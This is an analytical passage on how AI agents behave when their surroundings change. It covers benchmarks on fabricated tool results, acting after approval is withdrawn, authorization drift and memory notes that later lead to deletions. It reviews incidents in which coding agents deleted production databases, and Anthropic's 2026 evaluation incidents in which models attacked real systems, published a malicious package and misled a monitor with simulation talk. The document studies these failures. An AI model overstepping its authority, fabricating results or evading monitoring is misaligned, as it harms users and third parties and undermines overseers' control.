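Removal hurt every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 went from about 8 tool calls per task to 21 while completing less, because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed. Additions often helped, which seems to contradict MCPEvol-Bench, but the two studies used different kinds of tasks. Li and colleagues drew new tasks for each version, and those tasks could use whatever the shop had gained, so some of the differences between columns may come from easier or harder tasks. MCPEvol-Bench kept the old tasks, which is closer to the situation of an agent whose job stays the same while its employer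 adds tools for somebody else.

ProEvolve also shows that experience can become outdated. When the researchers gave each model a record of its past interactions, four of the five completed less in the shop with removed features than they did without it. However, adding the record changed the agents themselves.

### Wrong answers that look like finished work

A failed task usually does less harm if someone can see that it failed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents with a faulty tool still gave the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs. In 6% to 26%, they confidently stated a specific result they had never obtained. They tended to admit failure when a tool refused a request outright. Partial data was more dangerous, leading to invented answers in up to 38% of runs, typically because the agent accepted the faulty data when it first saw it.

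An agent that invents an answer has failed its task, even if it appears to have succeeded. With the courier's codes, the refund agent does its task correctly and the shop still loses money. Researchers have tested something similar by altering what a tool returns. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) includes a condition where a call succeeds but a number in the result is 20% to 60% too high or too low. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) pairs clean and altered runs of the same model on the same question. In one example, a tool attaches a plausible amount to the wrong store, although the source table is correct.

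An agent can catch that error by opening the table, but the refund agent can't catch a miscoded claim by opening the order record, because the record itself is wrong and only the driver and the customer know where the parcel went. So an agent could do well in such a test and still pay every miscoded claim.

*PolicyBank* (2026) extends τ-bench, a test with simulated customers, to cover policy updates after deployment. It includes cases where the written policy differs from what the organization requires. For instance, the written policy may forbid something without mentioning an exception that the organization recognizes, so an agent that follows the text turns away a customer with a valid request. This is the closest match to the shop whose managers decided to replace lost parcels but didn't update the agent's prompt.

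There is much less evidence here than for tasks that simply fail. These tests show that agents can pass on bad data or apply a rule that doesn't fit, but none of them changes what a code means in the source records and then measures what the user loses.

### Approval withdrawn while the system stays open

A boundary can move even when the systems still allow the same actions. Suppose a customer approves a change to an account, then withdraws the approval just before the agent makes the change. If the account system doesn't check approvals, it will accept the change anyway. In the terms used here, the agent still has permission to make the change but no longer has the authority.

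*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) added this situation to three τ-bench tasks: an address change, a return and a cancellation. Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all went ahead in every run after a late withdrawal. The benchmark's scorer checks only the final state of the database, so it gave them full marks even though they had crossed a boundary.

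A larger experiment used 18 tasks on simulated services. The prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received no signal in some runs, a notice in others, and a tool for checking the current status in the rest. Each task had two such events, tested in separate runs, so each model had 36 runs for each kind of signal. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task without authority.

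| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

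This is probably the cleanest evidence that a change in a model's surroundings can turn acceptable conduct into a breach. Santos-Grueiro also paired runs in which a model had behaved identically up to the change. In 34 pairs, Sonnet 5.5 finished without authority 29 times when it got no signal and never when it got a notice. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed the rule once they knew it applied, so most of their breaches came from not knowing.

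For 22 of the 36 changes, an agent without a signal had no way to learn of the change, and any completed task counted as a breach. A reader might reasonably blame the service for those breaches. In the other 14 cases, the agent could have learned of the change by rereading a record, but Sonnet 5.5 still completed the task without authority in 9 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet.

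The change in this experiment came in the middle of a task, after the agent had read an approval, but an organization's rules more often change between tasks. The refund agent would follow a new returns policy if it looked the policy up for each claim, but it couldn't if its prompt contained the old rule and nobody had told it about the new one.

### Access that an agent has but shouldn't use

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of boundaries, with 648 test cases, 13 models and 25,207 runs. The study tested whether agents comply with fixed permissions. "Drift" in the title means that an agent goes beyond its authority during a single run.

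Each case contains a legitimate way to finish the task and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent that has to write a follow-up email has everything it needs in the contact record, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed at least one boundary in 57% of its runs, and five Qwen models did so in 43% to 61%. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 3%, but it finished just 27% of its tasks, so it may have had fewer chances to overstep. The tasks generally didn't require overstepping, since in 86% of the cases analysed at least one run completed the task without crossing a boundary.

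Cao and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept a case only if the agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, which raises the rates. Some of the boundaries are professional norms that nobody had written down for the agent. When a human checked 20 of the cases, the legitimate path was workable in only 70%.

The results still matter for an unchanged agent whose permissions widen. Cao and colleagues found that agents often attempted things they shouldn't in settings with many temptations. An organization that gives an agent access to more of its systems shouldn't assume that the agent will ignore whatever its task doesn't require.

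### An action that becomes possible later

An experiment on widened permissions would run the same agent before and after an action becomes possible. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-session design. It tests 20 scenarios on 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

In one scenario, the first session's prompt leads the agent to see a team's wiki folder as a security risk that should be deleted. The agent can't delete the folder, because it is absent and the task allows only reading, but it can leave a note in its permanent memory. The later session has a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, saving changes to a shared code repository. The folder is now present, and the agent has permission to delete files. It reads the note and deletes the folder, which holds the only copy of the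 team's operating instructions.

Across ten of the models, the agent left such a note and later acted on it in 58% of runs when the opening prompt stated the harmful goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the agent cared about.

These figures don't show what happens to an unchanged agent, because the prompt and memory differed between sessions as well as the permissions. The control runs are more relevant, since they used the same pairs of sessions with a neutral prompt throughout. Although the harmful action became possible in the later session, the agent never took it, so the new permissions alone caused no harm in these 20 scenarios.

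Das and colleagues also ran a comparison that holds the memory fixed. They gave the later agent the same harmful note with and without the opportunity to act on it. It attempted the action in 72% of runs when the opportunity was there and in 32% when it wasn't. (Removing the opportunity could mean restoring the barrier, leaving a detector switched on or taking the relevant occasion out of the task, so permissions were not always the only difference.)

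This matters for the refund agent's read-only account, where the formula for expected harm assumed a fixed rate of attempts. Counting blocked attempts in these scenarios would have predicted harm in 32% of runs, less than half the actual figure. These percentages are not estimates for an ordinary agent, because the note had told the agents what to do. But they give reason to doubt that blocked attempts in old logs provide a safe upper estimate of harm.

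### How close these experiments come to real organizations

The labs have released stronger models than those tested here, and it is hard to say how well the results would apply to them. Stronger models may well lose less competence, since Opus 4.6 coped with edited servers much better than its rivals. Their conduct is harder to predict. The strongest models in Santos-Grueiro's experiment were the best at heeding a notice, but in the tests by Cao and colleagues, models that finished more tasks generally also overstepped more. Size alone doesn't explain the overstepping, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less than any of the four smaller ones.

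The changes are mostly synthetic. A language model edited the servers in MCPEvol-Bench, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed their own changes. They compared these with 11 entries in the public change logs of two software companies, Notion and Stripe, and found that nine were the same kind of change or close to it. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about real agent products. In five of them, an approval had remained in force after a change that should have ended it. In one, a user had approved a command that ran a script, and the product would still run the command after someone had rewritten the script.

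These checks suggest that the individual changes are realistic, but not that the combination of changes is. An organization may change its courier, its refund rule and its staffing in the same month, and the people responsible for each change may not know about the others. Experimenters isolate one change to find causes, but this hides any harm that occurs only when two changes happen together, such as wrong codes and an inattentive reviewer.

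Some kinds of change are also much easier to simulate than others. A researcher can rename a tool in seconds. Li and colleagues leave policy changes, permission limits and shifts in user behaviour to future work. None of these experiments includes a human reviewer who gradually stops reading. Producing such a reviewer in a laboratory could take months, and a simulated one would lose attention only at the rate its designers chose.

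## Incident reports in which an agent's surroundings had changed

Unlike researchers running an experiment, people investigating a real incident have to reconstruct what changed from memory, logs and public statements, often while arguing about who is to blame. Many of the best-known incidents involve a coding agent whose access let it delete something important. That alone doesn't show that anything around the agent had changed, because it may have had too much access from the start.

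Three tests help to tell a changed environment from a bad configuration: whether the agent had the same weights, prompt, code and memory as before; whether an identifiable change in its surroundings came before the harm; and whether the same conduct would have been harmless before that change. The refund agent passes all three when the new courier's drivers start to misuse "not delivered", because it pays the same kind of claim as before and only the meaning of that status has changed. If the shop had instead given the agent permission to delete orders on its first day, and it deleted some a year later, the problem would be the original configuration.

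### DataTalks.Club: a cleanup command and an old file

The engineer Alexey Grigorev gives the most detailed account of such a loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, which builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform lists what it has built in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as not yet built.

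Grigorev already used Terraform for DataTalks.Club, an online community whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate. He put the two in one setup anyway to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so a single command could now affect both.

Grigorev had also recently moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform, it found no record of any infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but the agent had already created some duplicates. He told it to work out which resources were new and delete only those, using Amazon's command-line tool.

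While the agent did this, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder containing the state file from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the old resources with the new. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup as planned and would instead use Terraform's destroy command, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

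The destroy command removes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

The agent was probably unchanged during that hour or so, since Grigorev mentions no new model or standing instructions, though he doesn't say whether its settings and stored notes had moved to the new computer with him. The state file did change, and this reversed the effect of the destroy command. Before the agent restored the old version, the file listed only what the interrupted run had built, so the command would have removed the leftover duplicates, as Grigorev wanted.

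This is a less clear example of changed surroundings than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the destroy command would have been disastrous on any day on the old computer, where the state file had always listed the platform. The command was safe only for the short time when the file was missing, so this was not a case of long-safe surroundings becoming dangerous. Second, the agent made part of the change itself. Grigorev offered the folder for comparison, and the agent put the old file into use. If the agent's conduct includes replacing the file as well as running the command, there was no earlier time when the same conduct would have been harmless. The refund agent, by contrast, has no part in how the drivers use their codes.

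Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them, never fully testing his backups, and having nothing in place to block a deletion. He now reviews every plan and runs every command himself. He has also moved the state file to shared cloud storage, so that it can't go missing when he changes computers. This last measure addresses the computer change that started the trouble, while the others would have been sensible anyway.

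### PocketOS: a key that opened too much

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

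To do so, it needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. With a single command that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database and its backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers can limit what a token does. Crane says they can't, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could create narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment within one project. The token in this incident covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice of narrower tokens obvious. A token limited to staging should have prevented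 the deletion. But none of the three kinds of token he lists is limited to a task such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live system, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the live database.

The loss was smaller than Crane feared. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he reported that his newest usable backup was three months old. But Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, later said his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

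Neither side describes a recent change that made the agent's access dangerous. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API had always deleted volumes immediately, whereas people who deleted one on the website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane doesn't say when he created the token, and nothing suggests that its permissions had expanded since. Before the token was in the file, the agent would have found no key and its attempt would presumably have failed, but nobody has said when the token was added or reported an earlier attempt. On the public evidence, the agent found a weakness in PocketOS's badly configured environment.

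The agent's conduct was also bad in itself, like the refund agent's attempts to delete order records. Its instructions told it not to run destructive commands the user hadn't requested, although the wording referred to git, a program that tracks versions of code.

In this incident, it was Railway's interface that stayed the same while its surroundings changed. Abdelwahab says engineers used to be Railway's main users, and a person who typed a command knew why they were typing it. Many customers now work through agents, which may not keep staging and production apart. The interface worked as before, but Railway could no longer assume that its users knew what they were deleting.

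### Kiro: a role with more power than expected

In December 2025, customers in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking what they spend. The *Financial Times* blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment."

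Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the outage to user error, specifically a "misconfigured role", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts.

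The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So the dispute seems to be partly about which division had the problem.

The accounts of the December outage from Amazon and the sources conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't describe what Kiro did. It may well be true both that Kiro chose a reckless way to make the change, as the sources said, and that a role with narrower permissions would have stopped it, as Amazon implies. Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer the explanation about access, but that explanation could still be correct.

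Both accounts leave out when the role became so broad. If an administrator had widened it in November, the outage would closely match the case of the refund agent whose read-only account gained write access. If the role had been too broad for years, nothing relevant had changed. "Broader than expected" fits either possibility, because people can be wrong about a permission from the day they grant it. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This suggests that some access hadn't required a review, but it doesn't show whether anyone had dropped an earlier one.

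### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still do everything it could do before. The unfinished version of the app also shared a database with the live version, which Lemkin hadn't expected.

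Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute the main facts. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit then separated development databases from live ones and added a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed both measures but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. For most apps, the agent now accesses live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

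The agent's later statement is harder to interpret. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr calls this deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain a false answer without intent to deceive. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have invented the answer or not known about the recovery options.

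Editing code was the agent's job until Lemkin declared the freeze, which made the same edits a breach. Deleting the live records would have harmed him even before the freeze, though the freeze made the deletion a more obvious violation. Unlike the agents that Santos-Grueiro tested without a signal, this one had also received the new rule repeatedly.

The gradual addition of real records to the database might matter more than the freeze. Programmers often wipe and refill a database while an app is unfinished, and doing so in the first days would probably have done Lemkin little harm. Wiping it became more harmful as he added records he wanted to keep, but the agent may have still treated the database as disposable. SaaStr doesn't say when the real records went in, so this is a guess.

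There is also little reason to think the agent had served Lemkin well until then. TechTarget quotes a post from 17 July, before he reported the deletion, in which he complained that the agent kept hiding bugs behind fake data. The agent had also accumulated days of conversation by the time of the deletion, and nobody has shown that this text played no part.

### How the cases compare

Another incident at Amazon is closer to the courier problem. In March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from "an outdated internal wiki". If the wiki page had once been correct, the tool could have given good advice from it until the systems it described changed. This differs from the courier case, in which the drivers started to write something different, because the wiki's text presumably stayed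 the same.

Amazon doesn't say when the change happened or whether the page had ever led to good advice. The tool only gave advice, and the engineer was the one who acted. The role of AI in the other outages is disputed too. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them.

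| Case | Was the agent unchanged? | Did a change in the surroundings come first? | Would the same conduct have been harmless before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Probably | Yes, the state file went missing and the old one then came back | Yes for the destroy command, no if replacing the file counts as part of the conduct |
| PocketOS | Unknown | None reported | Only before the token was in the file |
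| Kiro | Unknown | Unknown | Only if the role had once been narrower |
| Replit | Unknown | Yes, the freeze | Yes for the code edits, no for the deletion |
| Amazon's wiki | Unknown | Probably, but without a date | Probably, if the page was once correct |

DataTalks.Club is the only case in which a known change turned a useful command into a destructive one, and the agent helped make that change. PocketOS and the Replit deletion look like configuration failures, as does the Kiro outage unless someone shows that the role had grown. None of the five is a clean example of an unchanged agent that worked well for months until other people changed something around it.

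After the incidents, Grigorev took away the agent's power to run commands, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to programs, Amazon required peer review, and Replit separated its databases. Each repair changed the agent's surroundings, which is good evidence that better surroundings would have prevented or limited the harm, but not that the surroundings had got worse. The Therac-25 investigators had better evidence of that, because they could point to an older machine whose circuits had stopped the same error.

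### What a report would need to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and system prompt. Contextual factors include its task, its tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses and acts. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind. At DataTalks.Club, the restored state file would be a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to recognize what the file listed would be a cognitive error.

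This helps in choosing a repair, but it doesn't separate new problems from old ones. Excessive access, for example, is listed as a contextual factor whether an administrator widened the role last week or the role had been too broad for five years.

Ezell and colleagues also list the records investigators need. A report should give the exact version of the model and the system, the version of each tool, and the actions each tool makes possible. Developers should keep full logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, and a changelog for each new version of the model and the software around it. They should also record how the agent got access to a tool, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

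These records would answer several of the open questions. Version numbers and logs could show whether Replit's agent had changed, and copies of the state file would show what Grigorev's agent replaced. But the state of a tool just before an incident may not reveal a change made months earlier, so investigators would also need a dated history of permissions, settings, rules and data definitions, going back to a time when the agent did the same work without harm. One entry in such a history could be enough to answer the open question about the Kiro outage, and Amazon may already have it.

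Old logs matter too, because they are the only direct evidence of how the agent used to behave. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that it stored none for some customers under special agreements. If an organization widened the agent's permissions in March and the damage came in September, the logs from before the change might no longer exist.

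An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane calls his agent's statement a confession, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, when he asked for a reason. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't always reflect what produced the action. The statement lists some facts that people can check, such as the rules in the agent's prompt, but it can't establish why the agent broke them.

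Public databases contain even less information because, according to Ezell and colleagues, they depend on news articles and voluntary reports, which usually lack logs and details of tools. The AI Incident Database's record of the DataTalks.Club loss includes Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026), which reports that the agent ran the destroy command to prepare for a fresh start. Grigorev says it was still trying to remove duplicates. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes that deletion to a misinterpreted task and mentions significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. A count of causes based on such entries would include journalists' and summarizers' guesses along with the facts.

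It is impossible to say what share of agent incidents comes from environmental change, because so few reports include any history of permissions or configuration. Suppose a database has 100 reports. In 20, a dated record shows that a change in the surroundings made harmless conduct harmful. In 30, the records rule this out, and the other 50 have no such history. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Adding a thousand reports with the same proportion of gaps would not narrow the range. In real databases the range is wider, because a larger share of reports lack this history.

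Even complete records would cover only the incidents that somebody noticed. Grigorev saw within minutes that his platform was down, and PocketOS's customers had people waiting to collect their cars. The refund agent's mistaken payments cause no outage, so they might never appear in an incident database.

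## Anthropic's 2026 test incidents: a false statement about the environment

The public accounts of those five incidents leave out most of the logs, so outsiders can't test whether a different agent or different surroundings would have prevented the harm. Anthropic was better placed to test this after its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests in 2026, because it had transcripts and could run the same models again. It first blamed a failure in the test set-up, but within about six weeks it also blamed faults in the models.

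### A network that didn't match its description

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking skills before release. For these tests, it switches off the safeguards that block hacking in its products, because they would hide what the model can do. The tests are therefore safe only if the practice network is sealed off from the internet.

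According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner for these tests, had left a connection open, and neither company noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

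Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs, and later found a fourth. They involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
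| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository, where it published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and then a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | An unrelated company's systems | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An unrelated organization's machine | The model used up its token budget |

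In these incidents the environment differed from its description, but nobody has shown that it changed over time. Anthropic wanted to measure the models' skill without harming outsiders. Searching for the flag by any route would have done that if everything the models could reach had been part of the exercise. That assumption was apparently false from the start, whereas the refund shop's assumption about "not delivered" was true until the new courier arrived. The incidents are still relevant to unchanged agents, because an old prompt can become just as wrong when somebody changes the systems it describes.

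Part of the internal model's environment did change during a run. Its practice machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried to abandon the task, then tried seven more times, but a fault in the test software kept the command for giving up from working.

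### From an operational failure to a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received a false statement about their environment, and their task was to attack outside systems. Realistic details were weak evidence that a target was real, because designers of such exercises commonly include them. The internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign. Anthropic still criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone, regardless of what the model believed about its environment.

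While gathering transcripts in August for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. The new diagnosis came mainly from closer study of the first three incidents, since Anthropic has examined the fourth only briefly.

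Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, names two faults in the models. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, had already named both faults, calling the first "motivated reasoning", and added that the test set-up had contributed.

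In September, Anthropic also conceded that its first account had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic had assumed the model believed this. But the company didn't withdraw the operational explanation, and it still thinks none of the incidents would have happened on a sealed network.

### Restarting a model partway through

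To test what had caused the models' behavior, Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point and restarted the model from there. They left the transcript unchanged in some reruns and edited what the model had just read in others, for example by adding signs that a website was real. Another language model judged whether the restarted model took the harmful action, and the researchers compared how often it did so with and without the edits.

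Like the experiments described earlier, these reruns change the environment and keep the model fixed, but they have two extra weaknesses. Every rerun starts with a transcript of the model's earlier actions, so a model may continue those actions partly because it sees that it has already begun them. In the longer reruns, a Claude model invented the outside systems' responses. Anthropic gives no sample size for most of the reruns, so small differences between rates may mean little.

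The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. When they made the transcript show more clearly that the surroundings were real, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the practice network in about 45% of reruns, whether the researchers had made the surroundings look real, made them look fake or changed nothing. If the false statement's only effect had been to mislead Mythos 5, evidence against that statement should have made it more careful.

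Mythos 5 was not deterred when its target was probably real, but it did avoid the target once there was no doubt. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine it had contacted was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never published the package by the original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

It is less clear how far Mythos 5 knew that it might hurt someone. After the reruns with clearer signs that the environment was real, the researchers asked whether its actions could affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they could 17% of the time, compared with 10% in unedited reruns, but the margins of error overlap. Its answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note and 13% of the time otherwise.

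Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the original run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real after only 1% of its actions. These figures are hard to compare because the conditions differed. The researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original had to raise the matter itself. The copies also saw each piece without the earlier transcript, and so presumably without the statement that there was no internet access. A false statement from a trusted source should make an agent slower to believe evidence against it.

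An agent that is slow to doubt its prompt should still change its mind as evidence accumulates. Suppose the prompt leads an agent to put the chance of a real connection at 1%, and each new sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After three independent signs, the chance should be about 21%, and after ten it should be above 99%. The signs were not fully independent, because an elaborate copy of the internet would produce all of them, and Mythos 5 did offer explanations of this kind. But it never tested those explanations systematically in almost 1,900 actions. That failure, and the reruns in which it changed what it said but not what it did, are better evidence of a fault than the gap between 79% and 1%.

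Mythos 5's written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of the actions in the transcript, because the reasoning's talk of a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. With that reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%.

### Missing authorization and a lucky stop

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the practice network and shared a name with the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real therefore made little difference. When the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record.

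Signs that it lacked authorization worked much better. After the researchers added a notice from the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of what remained was reading pages or data. Attempts to change data, get round a login or scan the system fell from 21% to 2%. A firmer note from the operator of the test brought all action against the site to zero. (The published percentages would fit 48 reruns of each version, though Anthropic doesn't state the number.)

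Opus 4.7 also seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it. Its reasoning addressed whether it was authorized in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorized it and whether that authorization covered a real company's live system, it always acknowledged that it had none. One such question might have prevented the damage if someone had been there to ask it.

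The internal model's decision to stop had supported Anthropic's optimism in July. The researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognized a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original run may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if the same factors kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

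The evidence did play some part in the model's decision to stop. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a made-up one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

Another rerun supports the operational diagnosis. The researchers added an instruction saying that the model could end the task with a valid reason and without penalty if the test itself had broken down. When they restarted the internal model from the point where it discovered that its practice machine was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. A usable way to end the task would probably have prevented this incident even with the connection open, and perhaps the early Opus 4.6 incident too.

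### Changing the model and keeping the surroundings

The researchers also put other models into the same transcripts. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it held back on its next turn in about 23% of reruns, compared with about 85% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The harm at that point therefore depended on the model as well as the open connection. But Opus 5 almost never held back in the internal model's transcript, so it isn't safer in every such situation.

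To compare the models more fully, Anthropic simulated the exercise with a pretend internet, where the only solution lay outside the stated limits. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

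The two newest models did better than Mythos 5, but only roughly as well as Anthropic's other models. Opus 4.7, one of the models that had attacked a real company, scored 22%, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 21%. Mythos 5 looks like an exception, and the figures don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next.

Anthropic warns against taking the rates as forecasts. The automated system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work involves an impossible task with unclear limits. The models also took severe actions only when, in their reasoning, they treated at least part of the situation as fake. They were right about that, so the simulation can't show how they would act if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

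Anthropic looked for a cause in training. The results were inconclusive, but the company found a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that this practice made the model lazy, and staff found the other version much more usable, so the company released that one. In a later comparison, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

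Training may also explain why the models so readily assumed they were in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that makes this assumption during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to make it whenever they are unsure, which would be dangerous on the open internet. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by correctly saying that the website or application was simulated.

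### Similar conduct without the false statement

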